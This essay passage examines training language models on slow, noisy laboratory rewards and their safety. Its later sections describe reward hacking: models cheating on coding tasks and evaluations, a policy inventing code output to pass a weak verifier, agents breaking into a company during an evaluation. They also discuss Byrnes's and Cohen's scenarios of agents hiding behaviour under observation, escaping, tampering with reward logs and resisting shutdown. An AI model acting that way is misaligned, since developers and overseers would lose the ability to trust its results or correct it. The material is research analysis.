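In *EgoLAP*, Zha, Grover and colleagues (2026) trained the language part of a robot model to describe how two arms should move next. For each update, the model wrote 64 descriptions for each of 32 moments from recorded robot runs, and software scored all 2,048 against the recorded motions. A laboratory that made and measured 25 samples a day would need about 82 days to score 2,048 recipes. The warm-up alone, in which the changes to the weights gradually grow to full size, lasted 20 updates, which would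 take the laboratory about four and a half years.

Zha and colleagues avoided this cost because one recorded motion can score 64 answers, whereas every new recipe needs its own sample.

The figure of 25 a day comes from Radical AI. Rock-Torcivia gives it as the laboratory's capacity, so the average output may be lower. The robots make every sample and run the X-ray and oxidation tests without help, but people are still needed for tensile tests, which pull on a sample to measure its strength. A reward for strength would therefore probably arrive more slowly than a reward for purity.

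Output varies enormously with the type of experiment, as the projects described earlier show.

| Project | Output | Updates of 2,048 scores it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Altrove's oxides | 240 samples | 0.1 |
| Radical AI's alloys | About 25 a day at capacity | 4.5 a year |
| GPT-5.4's chemical reactions at Molecule.one | 10,080 reactions | 4.9 |
| GPT-5's protein-making reactions at Ginkgo | 36,000 reactions in six rounds | 17.6 |

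The two largest projects mixed small volumes of liquid, and robots can prepare many such mixtures at once. Even Ginkgo's 36,000 results would run out before the EgoLAP warm-up ended. Protein engineers usually have much less data. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* puts the typical supply at 100 to 1,000 measured sequences, at most half of what one such update uses.

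Failed runs reduce the supply further. A laboratory that started 25 runs a day would get about 3 sound results a day at the success rate Google's furnace had before its repairs, and about 17 at the rate it had afterwards. At Altrove, by contrast, only 3 per cent of samples lacked a purity figure.

Automated laboratories can also make errors that experts miss. R&D World describes AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which language-model agents turn a scientist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. The final version produced instructions that loaded correctly for four of five test experiments and had occasional trouble with the fifth, but the robot fully executed only two of the five. An expert who worked with the system missed some errors, including omitted stirring commands and an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. In training, a mistake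 like that would give the model being trained a normal-looking reward for a procedure it didn't write. The tests covered one laboratory and one instrument, so the failure rate may not apply elsewhere.

Training can use fewer than 2,048 scores per update. The robot that learned to put a container in a bowl improved with 32 attempts per update. At that size, 25 samples a day would support an update every 31 hours, or about 285 a year. With fewer scores, though, each update depends more on chance. Five updates were enough for one movement with one container, but a model meant to write recipes for thousands of compounds has much more to learn.

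*The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes slow checks from delayed rewards. Researchers have long studied tasks where the reward comes many steps after the action that earned it, and they have algorithms for that. A slow check limits how much data can exist. A better algorithm can't remove that limit, though it can get more out of each result.

### Results that arrive after the policy has changed

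In synchronous training, the policy writes a batch of answers, waits for every score, and then updates. If a furnace run takes a day, the processors sit idle for a day. Asynchronous training continues with whatever scores are ready, so the policy may have changed by the time an answer is used. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) defines this policy lag as the number of updates since the version that wrote the answer. Many systems cap the lag. *DORA* (2026), for example, uses an answer in an update only if its lag is at most a chosen limit, K.

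A higher limit on rollout age speeds up training, at some risk. *RLAX* (2025) reports that raising the limit from 16 updates to 32 cut the average time per update from 75 to 45 seconds, while the reward rose just as much per update. However, older rollouts slowed learning with a smaller model and only ten training examples. Newer methods tolerate more lag. The method in *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) stayed stable at 50 updates, and *COPC* (2026) reports gains that persisted at 64.

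At 45 seconds per update, 64 updates take 48 minutes. During a one-day experiment the policy would go through 1,920 updates, 30 times as many.

That comparison assumes the policy keeps training on something else while it waits. If the laboratory is its only source of rewards, each update has to wait for results, and the lag is roughly the number of samples in progress divided by the number per update. With 25 samples a day, a two-day delay and 32 samples per update, 50 samples are in progress and the lag is under two updates, which current methods can easily handle. A laboratory with a hundred times the capacity and the same delay would have 5,000 samples in progress, and the lag would rise to about 156 updates unless the developer also used more samples per update.

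Lag is therefore most serious for a developer who has a very large laboratory or who combines laboratory results with faster rewards. Periodic Labs plans to combine them, so its training will need to tolerate very old rollouts, as Agarwal called for in April 2026. He also counts simulations as slow rewards.

Importance sampling corrects for lag using the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older one. *FlashREINFORCE* stores the older probability with the rollout because recalculating it later can give a different number. The ratios multiply over a whole recipe, so the product for 500 tokens is about 145 if each has become 1 per cent more likely, and 0.007 if each has become 1 per cent less likely. One old recipe can therefore dominate an update while another has almost no influence. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives these large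 ratios as one reason longer delays make updates noisier.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reviews several remedies for staleness. Developers can cap each token's ratio, adjust the ratio for answer length, ignore tokens with extreme ratios, or reject rollouts that are too old. Rejection makes sense when a replacement takes seconds to generate, but in a laboratory it would mean throwing away a finished experiment.

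Reweighting also leaves the advantage out of date, which *COPC* calls advantage staleness. Suppose a recipe gave 60 per cent purity when the policy's recipes averaged 40, so its advantage was positive. By the time the result arrives, the average might be 80. The update would still reinforce the recipe, even though it is now below average, because the importance ratio changes the size of the update but not its direction.

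Old failures are riskier to train on than old successes. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that old rollouts still contain useful information, and traces training collapse mainly to tokens that had a negative advantage and that the current policy had already become much less likely to write. In an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), every random seed collapsed at the same batch, which suggests that the training setup caused the collapse and that restarting with a new seed wouldn't have prevented it.

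A developer with a fast estimate of the reward could train on it first and correct it later, as Raj (2026) proposes in *Retroactive Advantage Correction*. Suppose a predictor estimates a recipe's purity at 60 per cent, and the policy trains on that figure while the furnace runs. If the measured purity is 40 per cent, the software adds a correction of −20, multiplied by a capped importance ratio, to the advantage used in the next update.

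In a toy problem with three states and two actions, where slow rewards arrived 25 updates late on average, this reduced the error in the final policy by a factor of 48. Waiting for every reward reduced the error by a factor of 27 but took 26 times as long as ignoring the late rewards. The comparison set the importance ratio to 1, so it left out the drift that makes late rewards difficult. Raj has not yet trained a full language model this way.

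### The price of random error

Suppose the true purities of a policy's recipes have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so do the measurement errors. If the laboratory measures each recipe n times, the correlation between the true purity and the average reading is

r = σ_V / √(σ_V² + σ_X²/n)

where σ_V is the spread of the true values and σ_X that of the errors. One measurement gives 10/√200, or 0.71. Four measurements halve the error to 5 points and raise the correlation to 0.89. Put another way, a single reading ranks two random recipes in the right order 75 per cent of the time, and the average of four does so 85 per cent of the time.

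Repeating every measurement is nevertheless a poor way to train. Part of the randomness in an update comes from which recipes the policy wrote, and repeats don't reduce that. With a budget of 2,000 measurements, the laboratory can test 2,000 recipes once or 500 recipes four times. The variance of the update is roughly proportional to the variance of the readings divided by the number of recipes, which is 200/2,000, or 0.10, with single measurements and 125/500, or 0.25, with repeats. Testing new recipes once each is clearly better, because training averages over all of them anyway.

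For pass/fail rewards, the relevant quantity is

J = true-pass rate − false-pass rate

If a check passes 90 per cent of good products and 20 per cent of bad ones, J is the difference, 0.7. A good product then receives on average 0.7 more reward than a bad one, where a perfect check would give it 1 more. If J is zero, a pass gives no information about whether the product is good, and if J is negative, bad products receive more reward on average than good ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in group-relative training, the average difference in advantage between good and bad answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

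Their formula implies that the same check obscures the training signal more when success is rare. The table compares it with a stricter check that also has a J of 0.7 but never passes a bad product. The last two columns show how many measurements each check would need, relative to a perfect one, to give an equally clear signal.

| Check | J | Half of the recipes are good | 5% of the recipes are good |
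|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 90% of good products and 20% of bad ones | 0.7 | 2.0 times | 7.7 times |
| Passes 70% of good products and no bad ones | 0.7 | 1.9 times | 1.5 times |

When 5 per cent of recipes work, the lenient check passes so many failed products that only 19 per cent of those it passes are real successes. A laboratory attempting difficult compounds should therefore prefer a check that misses some successes to one that accepts failures.

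### Why the best result is usually too good

A laboratory often cares more about its best recipe than about the average one, but the best reading tends to be inflated by random error. If 64 recipes are equally good and each reading has a random error of 5 points, the highest reading is about 12 points too high on average. This happens even when the instrument works properly, because among 64 readings at least one is likely to have a large positive error.

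The bias is smaller when the recipes differ in true purity. If their true purities have a standard deviation of 10 points, the top reading among 64 is still about 5 points too high, because the recipe with that reading usually has both a high true purity and a measurement error that raised its result.

This luck mostly cancels out over a long training run, but a laboratory run may be too short for that. The bias also matters whenever someone uses the winner for another purpose, such as announcing a record, choosing which recipe to manufacture, or saving the best rollouts for a later model to imitate.

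### Training with imperfect verifiers

Most of the evidence on how much error training can tolerate comes from mathematics and code, where researchers can add errors deliberately and test the trained model with an accurate verifier. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 simple Python problems and corrupted the test results in several ways, including occasionally inverting the results of a whole group of rollouts and inverting those of individual rollouts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, including one in which Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions.

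| Experiment | Random error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, code | Up to 20% of groups inverted | Within 1 point of training without errors |
| Same | 30% of groups inverted | About 2 points lower |
| Same | 10% of individual rollouts inverted | Best score 3.6 points lower |
| Lv and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of questions inverted | 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors |
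| Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 30% of questions inverted | Training collapsed |

These results are encouraging but not precise. At 20 per cent of groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The experiments with individual rollouts used only two runs. Lv and colleagues' two models also responded very differently, so an error rate that is tolerable for one model may ruin another. Of the 46 training studies in the review, 44 used a Qwen model.

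The type of random error also mattered, with inverted single results doing more harm than inverted groups. Inverting every result in a group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens to a share p of the groups, the average gradient is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at 20 per cent it still points the right way, at 60 per cent of its strength. Inverting a single result distorts the comparison between that rollout and the rest of its group. Laboratory accidents such as a badly weighed powder usually affect one sample, so they resemble inverted single results.

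The direction of the error also matters. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Rad and colleagues trained a policy with a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false failures and 14.6 if most were false passes. The policy scored 20.8 when trained without errors.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on decimal arithmetic. Random error rates of 20 or 50 per cent mostly delayed learning. So did a verifier that rejected correct answers written in a certain format, because the policy learned to avoid that format. A verifier that accepted near misses had a lasting effect. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so nearly all the rewards were equal and the policy stopped improving.

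The worst result came from a verifier that passed any answer containing the word "python". The policy began writing code and making up the code's output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under an accurate verifier. The false-pass rate was low at the start of training, so an audit then would have made the verifier look safe.

The laboratory equivalent of the near miss is a lookalike compound that passes the analysis as the target. If the lookalike is easy to make, the policy may soon propose only recipes that produce it, and the reward will no longer distinguish between them.

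Not every systematic error leads to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined weak unit tests that accepted about 15 per cent of programs that should have failed. The wrong programs did not become more common during training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

Occasional accurate checks are of limited help. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, as the review describes them, using an accurate verifier on every tenth step meant that progress was delayed instead of plateauing permanently. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. To match that rate, a laboratory would have to check half of all updates with a more reliable technique, which might cost more than fixing the original analysis.

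A smaller amount of checking can correct false failures. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) sends about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier, estimates how many were correct, and uses that estimate to adjust the update. A laboratory could do the same by remeasuring one in ten failed products. The adjustment assumes that every correct answer is equally likely to fail, so it wouldn't correct the errors of a measurement method that always misses one compound.

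### Drift between batches

Instruments and furnaces change over time. Suppose that after a heating element wears, every product in a batch comes out 5 points less pure than the same recipe gave before. The policy didn't cause this shift and can't exploit it, but repeating measurements within the batch doesn't remove it. If random errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging four repeats reduces the typical total error to 7.1 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 5.1.

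Group-relative training partly protects against this shift. The shift cancels out of the advantages if the laboratory processes all the rollouts in a group together, but not if it splits them between batches. For example, if four recipes are equally good, but two measure 60 per cent in an ordinary batch and two measure 55 per cent in the worn furnace, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update then favours the first two recipes only because of the batch they were in.

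The remedy requires some waiting but no extra measurements. The laboratory should keep each group in one batch and assign furnace positions at random, in case one side runs hotter. If a group is too large for one batch, the laboratory can estimate the shift from the control recipe that runs in every batch, although a single control reading has its own random error.

This conflicts with one way of reducing delay. A group's advantages can't be calculated until its last result arrives, so *FlashREINFORCE* uses a single rollout per task and trains on each as it finishes. A laboratory that did this would be comparing results from different days, and any measurement drift would directly affect the rewards.

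Drift is also harmful when it affects some recipes more than others. If a worn heating element can no longer reach 1,100 °C, recipes that need that temperature will fail while cooler ones do as well as before. Subtracting the group's mean can't correct this, and a policy trained during that period would learn to avoid high temperatures.

### Stretching a small budget

A laboratory can make better use of its capacity by choosing its experiments carefully, repeating only the most important ones, or training on the same results more than once. The table shows what each would require of a laboratory that handles 25 samples a day and has already measured 64 equally good recipes once, with an error of 5 points.

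| Method | Benefit | Extra laboratory time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure all 64 recipes three more times | Reduces the winner's overestimate from 12 points to 6 | 192 measurements, or 7.7 days | Uses time that could go to new recipes |
| Measure the top eight recipes four more times | Reduces the overestimate to under 4 points if only the new readings count | 32 measurements, or 1.3 days | Misses good recipes that had an unlucky first reading |
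| Choose the next 100 experiments with a predictor | More useful results from the same number of samples | None beyond the 100 samples, which take 4 days | The predictor's errors affect the choice |
| Train on old results again | More updates from the same samples | None | Accuracy falls, and the same errors count repeatedly |

Repeating only the leading recipes takes the fewest measurements to find one that is really good. The final average should exclude their earlier readings, because luck helped those recipes reach the top eight. Measuring the winner once more after choosing it gives an estimate free of selection bias. Each repeat should start from new powder rather than rescan the old sample.

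Choosing experiments well matters more in a laboratory than in software. With pass/fail rewards and groups of four attempts, 88 per cent of groups contain both passes and failures if the policy solves the task half the time, compared with the 8 per cent calculated earlier for a robot that succeeds 2 per cent of the time. Software developers can generate the groups first and discard those with identical results, but a laboratory would already have paid for the samples, so it has to estimate the difficulty in advance.

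*Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* tests a method for choosing protein sequences in rounds of 100. After each round, the software fits ten predictors to all the results so far, then guides each new sequence with one picked at random. The new sequences concentrate on designs the predictors all score highly, but spread out where the predictors disagree, so the next measurements show which ones were wrong. The best and average scores both improved over several rounds. But those scores came from another predictor fitted to existing data, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with real laboratory errors.

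This method guides the generator without training it, which generally works better than fine-tuning when measurements are so few. That is a reason not to use reinforcement learning for a project with a few hundred results and one protein to improve. Training makes more sense if the developer expects to use what the model learns on many later projects.

Reusing old results takes no laboratory time, but it weakens the training. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch of rollouts, and average accuracy was lower at 16 than at 4 for all three algorithms tested. Accuracy partly recovered in every case with a correction for tokens that the policy had become less likely to write.

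Reusing a laboratory measurement also repeats its random error. The errors in ten measurements of similar recipes partly cancel, but a single measurement used in ten updates pushes the policy towards the same error ten times. Developers could limit this by mainly reusing results confirmed by a repeat measurement, and by keeping some recipes out of training. If the reward keeps rising on the reused results but the model's judgement of the reserved recipes does not improve, the policy has started to memorise the noise and needs new measurements.

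## Does training on physical outcomes make a model safer?

A laboratory with enough accurate measurements can train a model to make better materials. The choice of reward might also affect how honestly the model behaves on other tasks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. If learning to cheat on one task leads to misbehavior on others, a reward with fewer loopholes should reduce that misbehavior, because training would reinforce fewer dishonest attempts.

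The argument is plausible, but it doesn't cover every way of earning an undeserved reward. When METR asked, o3 correctly answered that its cheating was not what the user wanted. A model that keeps producing a compound the analysis software misidentifies as the target may have no such information. It would learn bad chemistry, but perhaps not a general habit of deceiving people. A model that shortens scans to hide impurities is closer to o3's cheating on coding tasks.

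Adding a physical reward also doesn't erase earlier training. If a model has already trained on unit tests that can be gamed, it keeps whatever it learned from them when a developer adds furnace results to its training.

The robot and diffraction experiments described earlier measured only how well the models did their tasks, so they can't show whether physical rewards reduce misbehaviour elsewhere. Stored diffraction patterns would allow a fairly cheap test, since it would need no furnace time. A developer could train two copies of one model to identify phases. The first copy's reward would depend only on how closely its answer fits the pattern, so it could raise its score by listing phases that aren't there. The second copy's reward would also penalise unnecessary phases. If the first copy then cheated more than the second on unrelated coding tasks, that would support the argument that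 harder-to-game rewards make models safer.

### Accurate measurements of the wrong thing

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give reinforcement-learning agents safe goals, doubts that basing an agent's reward on real-world outcomes makes the agent safe. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) discusses an example from Silver and Sutton's essay in which a user asks for help getting fitter and the agent earns reward based on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count.

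A capable agent rewarded for a user's steps and sleep could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or force them to exercise all day. Better instruments would expose the paint shaker, but the forced exercise would still earn reward because the steps are real. On a smaller scale, a laboratory agent with a year to raise the purity of a ceramic might take furnace time from every other project, even though its purity figures would be accurate.

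Developers normally deal with such behaviour by watching what an agent does, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. Byrnes accepts that this works now and will keep working for some time, but he expects it to fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction. Such an agent might behave well under observation while it copies itself to a computer its developers don't control.

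His second concern is that an agent may learn a goal that differs from its reward. Many people refuse an addictive drug that would strongly activate their brain's reward system, because they judge the plan before they experience the reward. An artificial agent could likewise judge its plans by a learned estimate of what is good. Training corrects that estimate only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action was to escape. A perfectly accurate purity reading wouldn't prevent this, because the error is in the goal the agent has learned.

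Byrnes's argument is about future agents that learn mostly through reinforcement learning. Today's language models get most of their abilities from predicting human text, and he takes their apparent kindness as some evidence that they are not secretly hostile. In his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that the problem will return in the next generation of systems, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than ordinary language.

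The laboratory models described so far all start from language models or from robot policies that imitate people, so Byrnes's argument applies to them only in part. It becomes stronger as reinforcement learning accounts for more of what a model does. He may also have been too optimistic about current models. In a comment below the April essay, he called o3's dishonesty a minor training problem that AI companies would fix very soon without new ideas. Fourteen months later, METR still could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often.

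The argument that all known rewards are dangerous consists of examples and a challenge to propose a better reward, so it is not a proof. The examples also assume an agent that can act almost anywhere, while a model that can only fill in furnace settings cannot bribe an examiner.

### Would an agent interfere with its own reward?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that problems can arise even when the measurement captures exactly what people want. In its thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

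Every reward the agent has received could be either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two have always matched, so the agent can't tell from past rewards which is right. It can find out by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the intended explanation, that the reward is the number on the box, and starts planning to control what the camera sees. In a laboratory, the reward could similarly depend on the purity of the powder or on the purity figure in the log.

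Michael Cohen explains the assumptions behind the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter add that advanced agents would beat people in a direct contest. The table lists these assumptions with reasons they might not hold for a laboratory model.

| Assumption | Why it might not hold in a laboratory |
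|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A model that writes one recipe at a time may have no need to |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of a test | A developer could deliberately build an agent that avoids such tests |
| It doesn't start out almost certain of the explanation people intended | A model with a narrow task may have no reason to consider the log |
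| It can test the explanations cheaply | A model that controls only the recipe text can't easily make the log disagree with the powder |
| Some course of action would let it secure its reward against people | Furnace settings alone are unlikely to offer one |
| A sufficiently advanced agent would defeat people who tried to stop it | Today's models may fall well short of that level |

A simple calculation shows when a test would be worthwhile. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.7, control of the log would earn 1 every time, and a test costs the agent one ordinary reward. If the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the log determines its reward, the expected gain from testing is

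0.01 × (1 − 0.7) × N

where N is the number of rewards still to come. The gain exceeds the cost of 0.7 once N passes 233. If the agent puts the chance at one in a billion, N must exceed 2.3 billion.

Cohen thinks a chess program would be in the second position, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one that involves a computer on Earth evaluating the game, and the program can hardly test which is right by moving pawns. An agent that runs a laboratory already needs a detailed model of cameras, computers and instruments, so an explanation in which its reward depends on the log adds little complexity.

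Staff could try to teach the agent the difference by falsifying some log entries and marking those rewards as invalid. Cohen replies that the agent could then conclude that its reward is the log entry unless someone marks it invalid, which also fits all the evidence. He thinks it might be possible to add enough complications to make that explanation implausible, and would like researchers to investigate.

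In this argument, the outcome is catastrophic because people would switch off an agent they caught with a piece of paper in front of the camera. To keep its reward high for a long time, the agent would need to prevent anyone from interfering. It could always use more energy to further reduce the risk to the camera, so Cohen and Hutter expect it to compete with people for all the energy available. But an agent could ruin a training run with only access to the log.

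In August 2026, METR found that agents had broken into a real company during an evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. This makes the first assumption easier to believe, but it doesn't show that those agents would have pursued control of their reward for its own sake.

### Do trained models pursue reward at all?

One reply to Cohen and colleagues is that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, but doesn't necessarily produce an agent that seeks reward. The researcher Alex Turner made this case in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Cohen's interviewer compares training to breeding from the best dog in a litter of ten. After many generations, the dogs may be excellent at the task without knowing that anyone was selecting for it.

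Cohen answers with the example of an agent that must master one unfamiliar video game after another. It can't know in advance what counts as success in each game, so it has to learn from something it observes, such as the score on the screen. It could then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls the score a reward. He also doubts that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without aiming for reward.

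The interviewer raises human evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their goal. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually lead. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for people to have evolved in response to them. A reinforcement-learning system can practise on imagined situations, including ones that have never occurred, so it can discard less successful goals much faster.

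Both sides may be right about different systems. When a policy writes a recipe and stops, the purity figure goes to the training software, and the policy doesn't need to see it. Turner's description fits this case well. GPT-5 at Ginkgo was closer to Cohen's video-game player, because it used each round's measurements to plan the next. A developer who trains a model over many such rounds has more reason to worry about interference than one who trains it on single recipes.

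Short tasks reduce an agent's incentive to control the log. If its objective covers only the purity of today's sample, it gains nothing from controlling the log next year. The developer must also make sure that the agent can't postpone the end of the task. However, an agent limited to short tasks won't plan a long research programme, which is much of what Silver and Sutton hope for.

Cohen would prefer developers to train agents to imitate people, because an accurate imitation of a person is very unlikely to take over the world. But there is little reason to expect imitation alone to produce discoveries that people wouldn't make. A compromise called quantilisation copies what a person would do on an unusually good day, such as one in their best 10 per cent. Cohen warns that too strict a cutoff removes the protection that imitation gives. An imitator may assign a dangerous action a one-in-a-million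 chance because it can't rule the action out, and a system that looks for the best one-in-a-trillion outcome could then choose that action.

### Can people correct the reward during training?

Silver and Sutton propose to correct a badly chosen goal with an adaptive reward, in which a neural network changes how much each measurement counts based on the user's feedback.

For a battery electrolyte, the reward might be

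R = w₁P + w₂C

where P is purity and C is conductivity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set their importance. Suppose one material scores 1.0 for purity and 0.2 for conductivity, while another scores 0.7 for both. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first material wins by 0.84 to 0.70. If the user complains that the pure materials barely conduct, the network could change both weights to 0.5. The second material then wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

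Silver and Sutton argue that people can often correct a bad reward by trial and error. In their example, an agent makes paperclips, and its reward would change as people became concerned, before it had used up all the Earth's resources.

This partly answers Byrnes, since users can correct many ordinary mistakes once they notice them. But changing the weights can't penalise something that none of the measurements records. If two recipes give the same purity and conductivity, they earn the same reward under every choice of w₁ and w₂, even if one releases a toxic vapour. Silver and Sutton would also let the network use what the user tells the agent, so a complaint about the vapour could affect the reward, but only if someone had detected the vapour first.

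Byrnes also objects that flexibility is useless if every available combination of measurements leads to a dangerous agent. He calls a system that chooses among a hundred such measurements a "100-dimensional snake pit". This objection is serious for an agent with wide powers. But if a model only proposes recipes, many combinations would produce nothing worse than poor materials, and adjusting the weight given to each measurement is a sensible way to improve the materials.

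Cohen and colleagues already assume a perfect measurement, so the proposal does much less to answer their argument. The user's satisfaction has to reach the system through a button, a message or a sensor, which gives the agent one more channel to interfere with. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that an agent that understood human distress would change course when it caused some, though he says he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent could also reduce signs of distress by coercing people.

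*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog essay broadly sympathetic to Silver and Sutton, points out that they don't explain which signal should take priority when two conflict. It also warns that an agent could learn what prompts people to intervene and use this to hide its behaviour. Adjustable rewards therefore work best when people can see the consequences of the agent's actions and the agent can't influence their feedback.

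Silver and Sutton suggest that the slowness of physical experiments may also make AI safer by limiting how fast it improves itself. This limit applies only to learning that depends on experiments, and a developer can remove much of it by switching to a simulator. Slow results also delay human correction. If a material's degradation takes six months to detect, a policy could train on a bad reward for six months before anyone knows.

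### Hazards that the reward doesn't count

A model can cause harm in a laboratory without escaping or tampering with anything. A purity reward depends on what remains in the crucible, so it does not account for material lost during heating. Even the elemental analysis that revealed the A-Lab's missing phosphorus couldn't show where it had gone.

Training could even favour such losses. Suppose a recipe for a lead compound starts with too much lead oxide, and the excess evaporates in the furnace. The product might be very pure, so the recipe would earn a high reward despite contaminating the equipment with a toxic metal. Unless the laboratory tests the air, the furnace lining and the waste, the recipe earns the same reward as a clean one.

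It is also easy to leave equipment damage out of the reward. Some of Altrove's samples fused to their crucibles, and a melt that leaks could ruin part of a furnace. The developer could subtract the repair bill from the reward, but the policy would have to cause damage before learning from the penalty. Reinforcement learning makes rare accidents more likely because it tries many variations. If one recipe in a thousand is dangerous, a laboratory that runs 2,000 recipes has an 86 per cent chance of running at least one dangerous one.

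Safeguards therefore need to act before the experiment starts. *LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that mixes solutions under the direction of a language model. Software checks that each proposed action is a complete and valid command, that it fits the current stage of the experiment, and that the robot and instruments can physically carry it out. For example, the software blocks the arm from picking up the pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. If an action fails any check, the robot stops, and the model receives an explanation and plans again.

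The system also keeps notes on what worked and which actions the software blocked, and retrieves the relevant ones for later experiments. In tasks that required a solution of a particular acidity, these notes cut the number of blocked actions by 60 per cent and the completion time by 48.2 per cent. The model's weights stayed the same, so this isn't training on a physical reward.

The fall in blocked actions is encouraging, but the software blocks only the mistakes it detects. The model may have proposed fewer dangerous actions, or it may have switched to dangerous actions that the checks don't cover. The tasks Wang and colleagues tested were also fairly low-risk, involving pouring, acidity and electrical conductivity. Checking that the robot can perform an action doesn't show that the resulting chemical is safe.

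If a developer uses such checks in training, a blocked recipe should score zero, like any other failure the recipe caused. But dangerous recipes that get past the checks can still earn a high reward. Fixed limits on ingredients, quantities and temperatures would give some protection, as long as the policy can't change them. Chemists should also review a sample of the recipes that pass, especially those with unfamiliar combinations of ingredients.

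A person could watch every attempt by Xu and colleagues' robot arm, but people can't watch each reaction in a laboratory that runs thousands at once. Such a laboratory needs gas detectors and automatic shutdowns that work independently of the model and its reward.
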